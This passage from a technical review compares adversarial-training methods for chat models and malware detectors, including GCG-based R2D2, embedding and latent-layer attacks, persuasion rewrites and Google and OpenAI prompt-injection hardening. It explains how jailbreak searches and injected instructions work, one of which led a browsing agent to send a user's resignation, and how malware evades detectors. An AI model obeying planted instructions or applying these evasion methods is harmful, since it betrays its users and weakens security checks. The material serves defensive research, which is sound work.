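Jain and colleagues also thought the computation this search requires could help the defender, since an attacker has to run the same search. The usual limit on the size of a change makes little sense for prompts, so they proposed limiting the attacker's number of model evaluations instead. On this view, a defence is worth having if it multiplies the computation an attack needs, even if the attack remains possible. The proposal's weakness is that a better optimizer than today's would find stronger attacks within the same number of evaluations, and they said they did not know whether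 one would be developed.

### How R2D2 reuses suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues made the search practical by starting each one from suffixes found earlier, an idea they borrowed from work on faster adversarial training for images. One update changes a model only slightly, so a suffix that nearly worked before the update is a good starting point afterwards.

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 cases, each with a prompt and the harmful opening it is meant to elicit. For each of its 500 model updates, it draws 8 cases at random, improves each with 5 GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. After every 50 updates it resets 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes diverse. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. With a fresh 20-minute attack for each case, the 4,000 attacks alone would have taken about 167 hours on the same hardware.

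The method saves computation by searching far less. Each visit to a case runs 5 search steps, compared with 500 in a standard attack. An average case receives about 111 steps over the whole training run, spread across several versions of the model, and a reset discards any progress on its suffix. The model therefore trains on weaker suffixes than an attacker could find by running a full search against the finished model, though Mazeika and colleagues tested the finished model with full GCG runs.

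Even the shortened search takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each example, which matches five GCG steps of 513 evaluations each. Their own search, which moves embeddings instead of tokens, needs 10 forward and 10 backward passes, and they calculate a 299-fold reduction in computation over a whole training run. They assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500, so the per-example comparison is more reliable.

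### Better optimizers since GCG

R2D2 uses GCG as a component, so a stronger discrete search, or one that needs less compute, would help it directly. Many variants reportedly improve on GCG, but researchers tested them on different models and often also changed the objective. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 optimizers under the same conditions: four open models, 15 harmful instructions, three random seeds for each, and a cap on arithmetic operations equal to roughly one original GCG run. They ranked the optimizers by final attack loss and did not measure whether the model then produced harmful text, although they note that the two are correlated.

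HotFlip came last by a wide margin. The relaxation methods GBDA and PEZ also did poorly, as they had in the experiments by Zou and colleagues. GCG had an average rank of about 5 out of 14. Two of its variants did better, PAL with about 3 and MAC with about 3.5. Differences of 1.48 or more are statistically significant. MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps (momentum), and PAL slightly changes how GCG samples candidates. Both refine an existing search method, as GCG did with AutoPrompt.

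RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, and it did as well as GCG. Evaluating many candidates evidently helps so much that a well-tuned search without a gradient can match a less well-tuned search with one. The gradient still helps somewhat, since PAL ranks about two places ahead of RAL with the same amount of computation.

These findings are encouraging for adversarial training, but indirect. Ranks don't measure how much computation a better optimizer saves. The benchmark allowed each optimizer a full-length attack, while R2D2 allows a hundredth of that per visit, so the optimizer that leads after 500 steps may not lead after 5. Ben-Tov and Sharif also mention a 2026 project in which AI agents look for better attack algorithms, so the methods in this comparison may soon be out of date.

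### Training on a lower bound

Danskin's theorem, which justifies training on the worst input, can be pictured with curves when the allowed set is finite. Each altered version of a program has its own loss, which changes with the detector's parameters. Plotted against one parameter, these losses form a set of curves, and the worst-case loss is the highest curve at each point. Where one curve is clearly highest, it stays highest after a small change in the parameter, so the worst-case loss has the same slope as that curve. A small update that lowers the loss on the worst version therefore lowers the worst-case loss too. Where two curves tie for highest, the update has to lower both, and following the gradient of only one may raise the other.

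The theorem requires the search to have found the top curve. If the search returns some other version $\hat{x}$, all that is certain is

$$L(\theta,\hat{x},y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)$$

The loss recorded during training is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The outer update lowers this bound, but the procedure does not guarantee that the worst-case loss also falls.

In an invented example, a detector has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 2, and a program has two allowed versions. The loss is $2-\theta$ on version A and $1+\theta$ on version B. At $\theta=0$ the worst-case loss is 2, on version A. If the search always finds the worse version, training raises $\theta$ until the two losses are equal at $\theta=0.5$, and the worst-case loss settles at about 1.5. If the search can find only version A, training continues to $\theta=2$. The recorded loss then falls to 0, but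 the worst-case loss rises from 2 to 3.

The gap can also widen because training can lower the recorded loss by making bad inputs harder for that particular search to find, instead of making the model robust. A detector with many feature pairs like the download and signature calls has a low recorded loss under any search that stalls at negative slopes, and no update would correct it. Image researchers had the same problem with defences that stalled the attacker's optimizer, which they called gradient obfuscation. Jain and colleagues note that white-box attackers can overcome such defences by changing the optimization procedure.

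This makes one of Mazeika and colleagues' results hard to interpret. When they ran GCG against the model trained with R2D2, the attack could not bring its loss down to a low value, as it could with the same type of model without R2D2. Perhaps few suffixes work on that model, or perhaps many do and GCG can no longer find them. The GCG loss alone can't distinguish these cases, so a different search is needed.

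Results from Jain and colleagues are direct evidence that searches over tokens miss successful attacks. They used GCG to look for suffixes that break the model and also read like plausible text, so that a filter for improbable text would let them through. Suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time on average, and suffixes of 20 tokens only 32%. A perfect search should do at least about as well with 20 tokens, since there are vastly more possible suffixes, but the larger space was harder to search with a fixed number of evaluations. For images, they expected an optimizer to handle this kind of combined objective without much trouble.

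Al-Dujaili and colleagues knew that their searches were approximate, but relied on the finding from images that training works in practice with approximately worst inputs. That was reasonable for photographs, where restarted searches end at nearly the same loss. The choice of search matters much more for malware. When Verwer and colleagues attacked a detector trained with rFGSM, 8.0% of the malware evaded it using rFGSM, compared with 63.6% using GRAMS with random jumps.

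## Searching when there is no gradient to follow

GRAMS and GCG use the gradient of the loss to choose which changes to test. In many settings there is no useful gradient, or the attacker cannot compute it.

Many malware detectors consist of decision trees, which apply a series of yes/no tests to a file and then give it a score. Suppose a tree gives files under 500 KB a 90% probability of being malicious and all other files 40%. For a 300 KB file, the gradient with respect to size is zero, because a slightly larger file gets the same score. Padding the file with another 200 KB would lower the score to 40%, but an attacker couldn't learn this from the gradient.

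A neural malware detector has a gradient, but it may be of little use to an attacker who changes the program itself. Some detectors read a report of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. When the attacker edits the program, the sandbox runs it and produces a new report. The attacker cannot differentiate through that run, and most changes to the report that the gradient favours correspond to no working program. Attackers who see only a model's outputs have no gradient. Gradients for single-token replacements are also little help to someone who rewrites a whole request to a language model, because every token and the length of the prompt change at once.

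Without a gradient, the remaining option is to propose a change, run the model and learn from the result. This can work as well as using the gradient, since one of the optimizers that Ben-Tov and Sharif compared used random numbers in place of the gradient and still matched GCG.

### A trained attacker for malware

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. In this method a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. They call their system AutoRobust. The update rule, in its simplest form, shows why the detector needs no gradient:

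$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the agent's parameters, $\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent chooses change $a_t$ when the program's report is in state $s_t$, and $R$ is the reward, for instance 1 if the malware evades detection and 0 otherwise. The formula uses only the gradient of the agent's own choice probabilities. The detector only has to supply $R$, so it could be a decision tree or a commercial product that returns only a verdict.

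Tsingenopoulos and colleagues experimented on a neural network detector from a widely used commercial antivirus, which an industrial partner provided. The detector reads 13 lists summarizing a program's sandbox run, including the files it wrote, the registry keys it read, the commands it executed and the Windows functions it looked up. The researchers ran 26,200 Windows programs for 150 seconds each. About 8,600 were benign and came from a public software repository, and 17,600 were malware. The malware came from only three families, because the researchers could not safely connect it to a network and needed samples that would act maliciously offline.

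The agent may add an entry to any list and replace any entry except the name of a Windows function, since swapping functions could break the program. It may not remove entries, because that would require rewriting the source code. When it renames a file, the software changes the name everywhere else in the report, so that the report still describes a possible program.

The changes allowed here include replacing a file name, which turns one feature off and another on. Al-Dujaili and colleagues allowed only additions, so a detector that withstood every possible addition could still fail against these changes.

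Training ran for 15 rounds. In each, a new agent learned to attack the current detector by changing up to 1,000 or 2,000 entries per report (an average report has about 1,000). The detector then trained for one epoch on a mix of original and altered reports, with the altered malware still labelled as malware. Each agent started from scratch because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector, while a new one could still learn to evade it. After the last round, the researchers trained one more agent against the finished detector and tested it on programs that neither had trained on.

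The evasion rates below count only malware that the detector had classified correctly before any change. The last two columns are for a second version of the detector, which sorts malware into families.

| Attacks used in training | Malware or benign, 1,000 changes | Malware or benign, 2,000 changes | Family, 1,000 changes | Family, 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
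| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Before training, ten changes were often enough to evade the detector. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that the attack's final success rate is "always 0", but in their results this is true only for the smaller budget. Accuracy on unaltered programs was 99.0% before AutoRobust and 99.1% after, and it stayed at 98.8% for the family version.

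They also found that in the first rounds the detector relied heavily on file names, which an attacker can change freely. The share of file names fell over the rounds, and in the family version the Windows functions became the most important entries. These are the only entries the agent cannot replace, so the detector seems to have learned something about what an attacker can and can't alter.

### The case against training in feature space

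Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that the gradient-based row of the table shows a general problem. A gradient step usually leads to a point that no program can produce. Moving that point back to the nearest valid report takes computation and often departs from the direction of the gradient. The detector therefore trains on regions that no attacker will reach. They cite Dyrmishi and colleagues, who found that realistic attacks can be much more effective for hardening a model. They also cite work on images in which training on one kind of distortion made a model more vulnerable to others.

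The experiment doesn't show why the detector hardened with gradient-based training did poorly. Both hardened detectors faced the same kind of attacker, an agent with AutoRobust's list of moves. One had trained against exactly those moves for 15 rounds, while the gradient-trained detector had not trained against them at all. Its poor result may come from the unrealistic changes used in its training, from a weak gradient search, or simply from facing an unfamiliar attack. Gradient-based training had almost no effect on the detector's vulnerability.

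Pierazzi and colleagues' proof implies that training in feature space can still work in principle, if the set of perturbations includes the changes attackers make and the search finds the most damaging ones.

AutoRobust also works in feature space, since the agent edits reports and not the program files. Editing the files would require a 150-second sandbox run after every change, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues calculate that a full training session would take about seven years on their equipment. Editing reports took 45 hours. To check that the edits were realistic, they modified the sandbox's monitoring software to make the same changes while a program was running, and inspected a few of the resulting traces by hand. They point out that a defender needs only the features of a realistic attack, whereas an attacker has to build the actual program. They therefore advise limiting the changes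 in feature space to those a real program could produce.

They also offer a theorem: a detector is robust with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible agent has an expected reward of $1-p$. With a reward of 1 for evasion and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the evasion rate, so the theorem is close to a definition. Its weak point is "best possible". For any agent $\hat\pi$ that someone has actually trained,

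$$1-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R]\;\ge\;1-\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]=p$$

The measured robustness is always at least as high as the true robustness. An evasion rate of 0% is therefore a lower bound on the rate an attacker with the same moves could achieve, just as the loss found by a gradient search is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Rewritings by a second language model

The simplest way to search for attacks on a language model without gradients is to have another model rewrite the harmful request. *MIXAT* does this in a training method called PAP-AT, which picks one of 40 persuasion strategies at random, has a model rewrite the request using that strategy, and trains the chat model to refuse the result. Other rewriting attacks repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target's replies, but this one doesn't need a reply.

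Strictly speaking, PAP-AT has no inner search. It trains on a random member of the allowed set instead of the worst one, so it lowers the average loss. Suppose 39 strategies give a loss of 0.1 on some request and the fortieth gives 4. The average is only about 0.2, but an attacker would use the fortieth. That strategy turns up in one rewriting out of 40 across all requests and produces a large update when it does, but PAP-AT has no mechanism for concentrating on it.

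In exchange, it needs very little computation. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took under three hours on two A100s and cost about $9, including less than $1 for the rewriting. *MIXAT* reports a cost of $192 for R2D2 on a model of the same size. For a 32-billion-parameter model, PAP-AT took three hours on two H200s, a later data-centre processor. Gradient searches over tokens take far more computation. When the researchers added GCG suffixes to 10% of the examples for their main method, using only 100 search steps per suffix, training time on one H200 rose from about two hours to 16.

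The narrowness of the method shows in its results, since PAP-AT protects well against persuasive rewritings and poorly against GCG suffixes.

*MIXAT* also tests whether attacks need to be updated as the model trains. Its main method slightly shifts the embeddings of the rewritten requests, and normally computes these shifts against the current model. A static version instead used attacks that were all generated in advance, against the model before adversarial training. This raised the at-least-one success rate, the share of harmful requests for which any attack in the test set succeeds, from 15% to 25% for one model and from 25% to 55% for another, Meta's Llama 3 8B. The test used 40 requests, so the increases amount to four and twelve requests, and the second is harder to attribute to chance.

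### Developers against their own attackers

The companies that build chat models have moved towards using attackers that learn from the target's behaviour, mostly to defend against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on a model that reads a user's email or calendar and can take actions there. An attacker hides an instruction in a message to try to make the model send them the user's private data. DeepMind's automated attacks had no access to gradients and used either the model's outputs alone or its output probabilities as well.

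The team ran three attacks, TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, and had a language model generate thousands more injections modeled on the successful ones. They paired each injection with a response that ignores the planted instruction and does what the user asked, then trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs, with some additional reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function, but the calendar function appeared only in the tests. The rates below are for the most successful injection each attack found in a new search against each model.

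| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The six rates average 89% for the older model and 42% for the newer. Nearly all of the protection against Beam Search, which appends random tokens, carried over to the calendar. TAP and Actor-Critic write ordinary sentences, and TAP remained almost as effective on the calendar as before. These attacks also produced the training data, so an unfamiliar attack could be even more effective.

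The table compares two generations of Gemini, but there is no version of Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training to compare. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made it easier to hijack, as sometimes happens with models that follow instructions better. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests, but we can't tell from the table how much more.

Before these tests, the team tried Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections that they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues saw the same effect when their old agents failed against a detector that new agents could still evade.

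A much simpler measure worked better than adversarial training in the calendar test. Shi and colleagues placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the adversarially trained model fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning brought the rate down to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, so most of the protection in that test came from the warning. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning is probably too closely tailored to their simple one-step scenario, and that it would get in the way of users who do want the model to share their data.

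*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that operates a web browser for the user. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model to plant instructions that mislead this agent. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator and gets back the agent's full reasoning and actions, which outsiders cannot see. In one case, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, prioritizing those it was still failing against, and released it to all Atlas users. The post gives no attack success rates from before or after this training, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

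In GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues published in July 2026, an attacker trains at the same time as "a collection of diverse defender LLMs", a method OpenAI calls self-play (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The defenders must also complete their original tasks, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. Otherwise, a defender could do well by ignoring everything it reads.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the test scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model trained this way, fails a sixth as often on a benchmark of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, which is four months older. This ratio is hard to judge without the underlying rates, since a fall from 60% to 10% and one from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold. As with Gemini, the two models probably differ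 in more than their adversarial training, and the figures come from OpenAI itself.

### Queries, repertoire and the judge

AutoRobust's agents made 50,000 to 200,000 changes per round, and the detector classified the modified report after each one. Over 15 rounds, that is 750,000 to 3 million classifications. The detector is small enough for this to finish in two days, but each round yields fewer adversarial examples as the detector improves. If a round has 200,000 steps and every attempt fails after 1,000 changes, it covers only 200 programs.

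For language models, each query takes much more computation, but attackers need surprisingly few. The best injections against Gemini 2.5 took between about 1,600 and 12,500 queries. A highly successful one against the smaller Flash version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10, which is little for an attacker who can use the same text on many users. Defenders have a harder job because they need many injections to train on, and each of DeepMind's attacks produced fewer than 20. A model generated the thousands in the training data by imitating the successful ones, so their variety depends more on imitation than on search.

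The attacker's moves are easiest to describe for malware. AutoRobust's fit in a short list, and a defender can argue about whether it is complete. The list leaves out changes to the source code and anything the report does not record, such as the order of events. PAP-AT has 40 strategies. A model that writes free text has no such list, and OpenAI says its Atlas attacker found strategies that had not come up in its human testing or in outside reports. This freedom makes the attacker better, but nobody can say how many of the possible attacks it has covered. Shi and colleagues call the protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable".

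The searches also differ in how reliably they can tell that an attack has worked. For malware, a search can rely on the detector's score, provided the permitted changes keep the program working. For prompt injection, software can check whether the model called the attacker's chosen function with the right data, but a yes/no answer gives a search little guidance. Gemini sometimes called the right function but sent the word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the private data, and Shi and colleagues could not tell whether such a near miss was worth pursuing. They ended up scoring attempts in the TAP attack by how closely the output's text resembled the desired function call.

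Judging whether an attack has drawn out a harmful response requires a language model, and *MIXAT* acknowledges that such judges make mistakes. The attacks also involve chance. Three runs of PAIR, a rewriting attack, against the same adversarially trained model succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time.

Rewriting can also change what is being asked. In one of *MIXAT*'s examples, a request for instructions for attacking a database becomes a question about how an ethical hacker might test one for weaknesses, and *MIXAT* counts a helpful answer as a successful attack. A person might reasonably call that answer good, but training on this rewriting would teach the model to refuse the question.

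Even with a reliable judge, the search can stall. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, some their own and some from other researchers. They attacked each defence both by searching against the defended model and by reusing injections from the undefended one. The reused injections did better in 8 of 24 comparisons. A perfect search would never do worse, because it could have used the same injections. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search a poor signal while remaining just as vulnerable. Image researchers had the same trouble with defences that hid the gradient.

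## Training on points that no real input can reach

rFGSM rounds its relaxed point back to a row of bits, and GCG tests thousands of token replacements, because an attacker needs a valid input at the end. A defender who only wants training data can drop that requirement, stop at the relaxed point and train on it as it stands. The search then takes a few gradient steps. The drawback is that the model learns to withstand inputs that nobody can send.

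A one-feature example (invented) shows how far the training can miss. Suppose that setting one absent feature of a malicious file to the value $a$ changes the detector's loss by

$$\Delta L(a)=a-1.5a^2$$

The slope is $1-3a$, so a gradient search that starts at $a=0$ climbs to $a=1/3$, where the loss has risen by 0.167. But a real program either contains the call ($a=1$) or doesn't ($a=0$), and adding the call lowers the loss by 0.5, which makes the file easier to catch. The search still returns $a=1/3$, so the outer update trains the detector against a threat that cannot occur.

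That wastes effort but doesn't leave the detector exposed. Missing a point that a real input can reach is worse. Suppose the change in loss is $-a+2a^2$ and the search can move $a$ by at most 0.1. The loss falls over the whole permitted range, so the search returns the unaltered file. But an attacker who adds the call sets $a=1$ and raises the loss by 1.

The two errors come from different relaxed sets. The first search covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, which includes both real values. With $m$ features, the box of all values between 0 and 1 contains every possible row, so

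$$\max_{a\in\{0,1\}^m}\Delta L(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in[0,1]^m}\Delta L(a)$$

A detector with a low loss everywhere in the box is safe on every real row, but training guarantees this only if the search finds the true maximum. The second search covers a small region around the original that contains no other valid input, so a low loss there does not by itself imply anything about altered programs. The embedding ball that Xhonneux and colleagues use for language models is such a region.

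### Ten steps inside the ball

Xhonneux and colleagues trained chat models with two methods, CAT (continuous adversarial training) and CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), which share one inner search. Each harmful request $x$ in the training data comes with a refusal $y$, always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$. The search takes ten steps on the shift $\delta$ of the request's embeddings:

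$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the search keeps every token's shift inside the ball. This is the sign rule of dFGSM without the rounding.

CAT follows the search with the usual outer update, towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply, and also trains on ordinary chats to keep the model useful. CAPO needs no ordinary chats, because its loss ties the model to its own starting point $\theta_0$:

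$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model prefers the refusal under attack than the original model did without one. For the Gemma model, $\beta$ was 0.25, so the loss is zero at $h=2$, where the trained model's odds of the refusal against the harmful reply are $e^2\approx7.4$ times the original model's. The loss rises beyond that point, which discourages an even stronger preference for the refusal.

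One search by CAT or CAPO takes about 128 times fewer forward and backward passes than one by R2D2. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAPO takes 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, and by the same count CAT would take about 708 times fewer. Both whole-run figures assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked requests each, a batch size taken from R2D2's code repository. With the 8 requests per update that Mazeika and colleagues describe, R2D2's attacks take about 41 million passes, and the reduction falls to roughly 74-fold for CAPO and 176-fold for CAT.

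Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether this training protects against real prompts by running GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on the first 40 prompts of the HarmBench test set. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Adversarial training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
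| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Two entries are uncertain. The appendix labels the Zephyr model in the CAT row "CAPO", but the main text gives the same 10% for CAT and mentions CAPO only for Gemma and Phi-3. R2D2's rate against PAIR is 60% in the appendix and 40% in the main text.

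GCG succeeded less often against every trained model, although no point in the ball contains a suffix. This is evidence that robustness can generalize from unreachable points to reachable ones. Protection against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, was inconsistent. CAT did not protect Phi-3-Mini against PAIR, and on Mistral it stopped PAIR on only 5 of the 40 prompts, a small effect compared with the variation between repeated PAIR runs in the *MIXAT* tests. Measured success rates of zero are also uncertain, since a model that withstands all 40 attempts could still have a true attack success rate of about 7%.

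Xhonneux and colleagues found that, without the embedding attack, the same CAPO-style training changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points (one prompt) in either direction, so the protection depends on the embedding shifts. An attack with a single large step worked about as well in training as one with ten steps, cutting GCG's success on Gemma by 62.5 points. Single-step training had failed on images only when the alterations were large, and the embedding shifts are confined to a small ball.

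Their other argument is a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, so they suggest that embedding attacks could replace GCG in testing as well as training. But that correlation and their p-value of 0.0075 are what four data points would produce, and all the models were variants of Gemma trained in one way. These results can't show that the two losses will be correlated for a differently trained model.

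When they removed the limit on the shifts, the embedding attack broke every model. They took this as a sign that the training had not merely hidden the gradient, and for embedding attacks it is evidence against that explanation. It also means the models stop being robust somewhere beyond the ball, which is where the embeddings of other tokens lie.

### Shifting the hidden layers

A language model passes its embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. In latent adversarial training, the inner search shifts these intermediate numbers. Casper and colleagues, who developed the first version for language models, searched for shifts that made the desired answer less likely, as in the original min-max formula. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead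 searched for shifts that made a particular harmful reply more likely. They found that the earlier, untargeted version did about as well as theirs against some attacks and much worse against others.

Their search shifts the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt. The hypothesis behind going deeper is that later layers represent more abstract features than single words, so one shift there might correspond to many different jailbreaks. It might also correspond to none, because there may be no prompt that produces those activations.

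An experiment on Llama 3 8B compared the original model with one that received refusal training on unaltered requests and one that also received embedding and hidden-layer attacks. GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original, 3.9% after refusal training alone and 0.9% with the attacks added. In the same order, the rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3% for PAIR, and 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8% for prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

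Refusal training without any inner search produced most of the gain against GCG, whereas in the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues, training without attacks produced none. How much of the gain comes from the unreachable points therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training. The Llama 3 comparison adds shifts to the embeddings and the hidden layers at once, so it can't separate their contributions.

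The low attack success rates are also uncertain. A language model judged the replies, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from reading them that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed, which would make the true rates lower. But they also managed, with difficulty, to jailbreak the trained model by hand.

Their compute figures help check the 299-fold claim. On Llama 2, their method took over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Counting passes therefore overstates the reduction in compute, though a 36-fold reduction is still large.

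### Giving the hardest points more weight

CAT and CAPO average the losses of all the attacked requests in a batch. In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the embedding search and changed the average. Their method, WARDEN, trains on the worst reweighting of the batch that stays within a set distance $\epsilon$ of equal weights. (This $\epsilon$ measures weights, not embeddings.) The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With that choice the objective becomes

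$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on attacked request $i$, $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weights favour high losses. Each request's share of the update is proportional to $\exp(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$.

In a batch of 40 requests where 39 have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 4, plain averaging gives the high-loss request 2.5% of the weight. With $\lambda+\kappa=10$ it gets about 3.7%, and with $\lambda+\kappa=1$ it gets 56%.

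Zhang and colleagues also tested on 40 HarmBench prompts, averaging the success rates of direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral 7B, WARDEN's reweighting cut CAPO's average from 44.1% to 20.6% when $\lambda$ was recalculated at every step, but raised it to 53.6% when $\lambda$ was fixed at 5. Success rates were lowest at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.1 and rose at larger values. On Zephyr, the reweighting cut CAPO's average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless queries the model answered from 97.5% to 47.5%.

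The weights come from losses at shifted embeddings, and the request with the highest loss there may not be the easiest to jailbreak in words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing the hard examples already in training "does not guarantee robustness to substantially different unseen attacks". They also found that the released CAT version of Llama 2 resisted GCG hardly better than the original.

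### Malware when the attacker's moves are unknown

Speed was the main reason to train language models on unreachable points. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, did so because they couldn't define the allowed set. They had entered a 2019 contest, organized by MIT Lincoln Lab, to sort Windows malware into five types. The organizers altered some of the test files without saying how. They also replaced the names of all 106,428 features with numbers, so entrants didn't know what the features meant and couldn't tell which changes would break a program.

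Li and colleagues therefore used what they call adversarial regularization, perturbing the feature vectors slightly in whatever direction raised the loss, without trying to preserve the malware's function. Their ensemble of ten networks won the contest. After the organizers released the correct labels, Li and colleagues measured each component's contribution using the macro F1 score, which averages accuracy-like scores over the five types so that rare types count as much as common ones. On the altered files, an undefended network scored 35.0% and one trained on perturbed vectors scored 58.9%. This training lowered the score on unaltered files by about one point.

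The perturbations helped a good deal against attacks the defenders had never seen, but Li and colleagues found that the network started to memorize the perturbations. After about 10 passes through the training data, its loss on the altered test files began to climb, while its loss on unaltered files barely changed until nearly 100 passes.

A second experiment compared two detectors on Android apps from the DREBIN dataset. One was trained on small perturbations that ignored whether the app would still work. The other was trained on feature additions and removals that Li and colleagues considered feasible. The table gives evasion rates for 800 malicious apps under white-box attack.

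| Attack | Undefended | Perturbations ignoring function | Feasible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| PGD-Adam | 98.9% | 10.4% | 4.9% |
| BGA | 100% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| BCA | 100% | 83.4% | 38.9% |
| Mimicry | 88.4% | 85.1% | 31.8% |

FGSM, PGD-Adam and BGA follow the gradient and can change many features in one step. BCA changes one feature at a time, and the mimicry attack copies features from benign apps. Training on perturbations that ignored whether the app still worked protected nearly as well as training on feasible ones against the first three attacks, but gave almost no protection against the last two. BCA had been the weakest attack on Al-Dujaili and colleagues' undefended detector, so the ranking of attacks by strength doesn't carry over from one detector to another.

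Some of the good results may also overstate the detector's robustness. When the attacker ran BGA on a substitute model and transferred the altered apps, 28.9% evaded the detector trained on function-ignoring perturbations. When the attacker ran BGA on the detector itself, only 8.5% did. An attacker with full access can also use a substitute, so full access should never make the attack weaker. Li and colleagues attribute this result to gradient masking, meaning the detector's gradients had become misleading.

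Even the list of feasible changes was only approximate. Li and colleagues altered ten malicious apps and tested both the original and altered versions on an emulator. Eight of the originals and five of the altered versions ran.

### Unrealistic training, realistic attacks

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether hardening a model with unrealistic attacks protects it against realistic ones. For each of three tasks, they hardened one model on the output of a realistic attack and another on the output of an unrealistic attack, then ran the realistic attack on both. The motive was again to save computation, since the realistic attack took 45 seconds to make one altered malware file and the unrealistic attack took 0.002 seconds.

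| Task | Undefended | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
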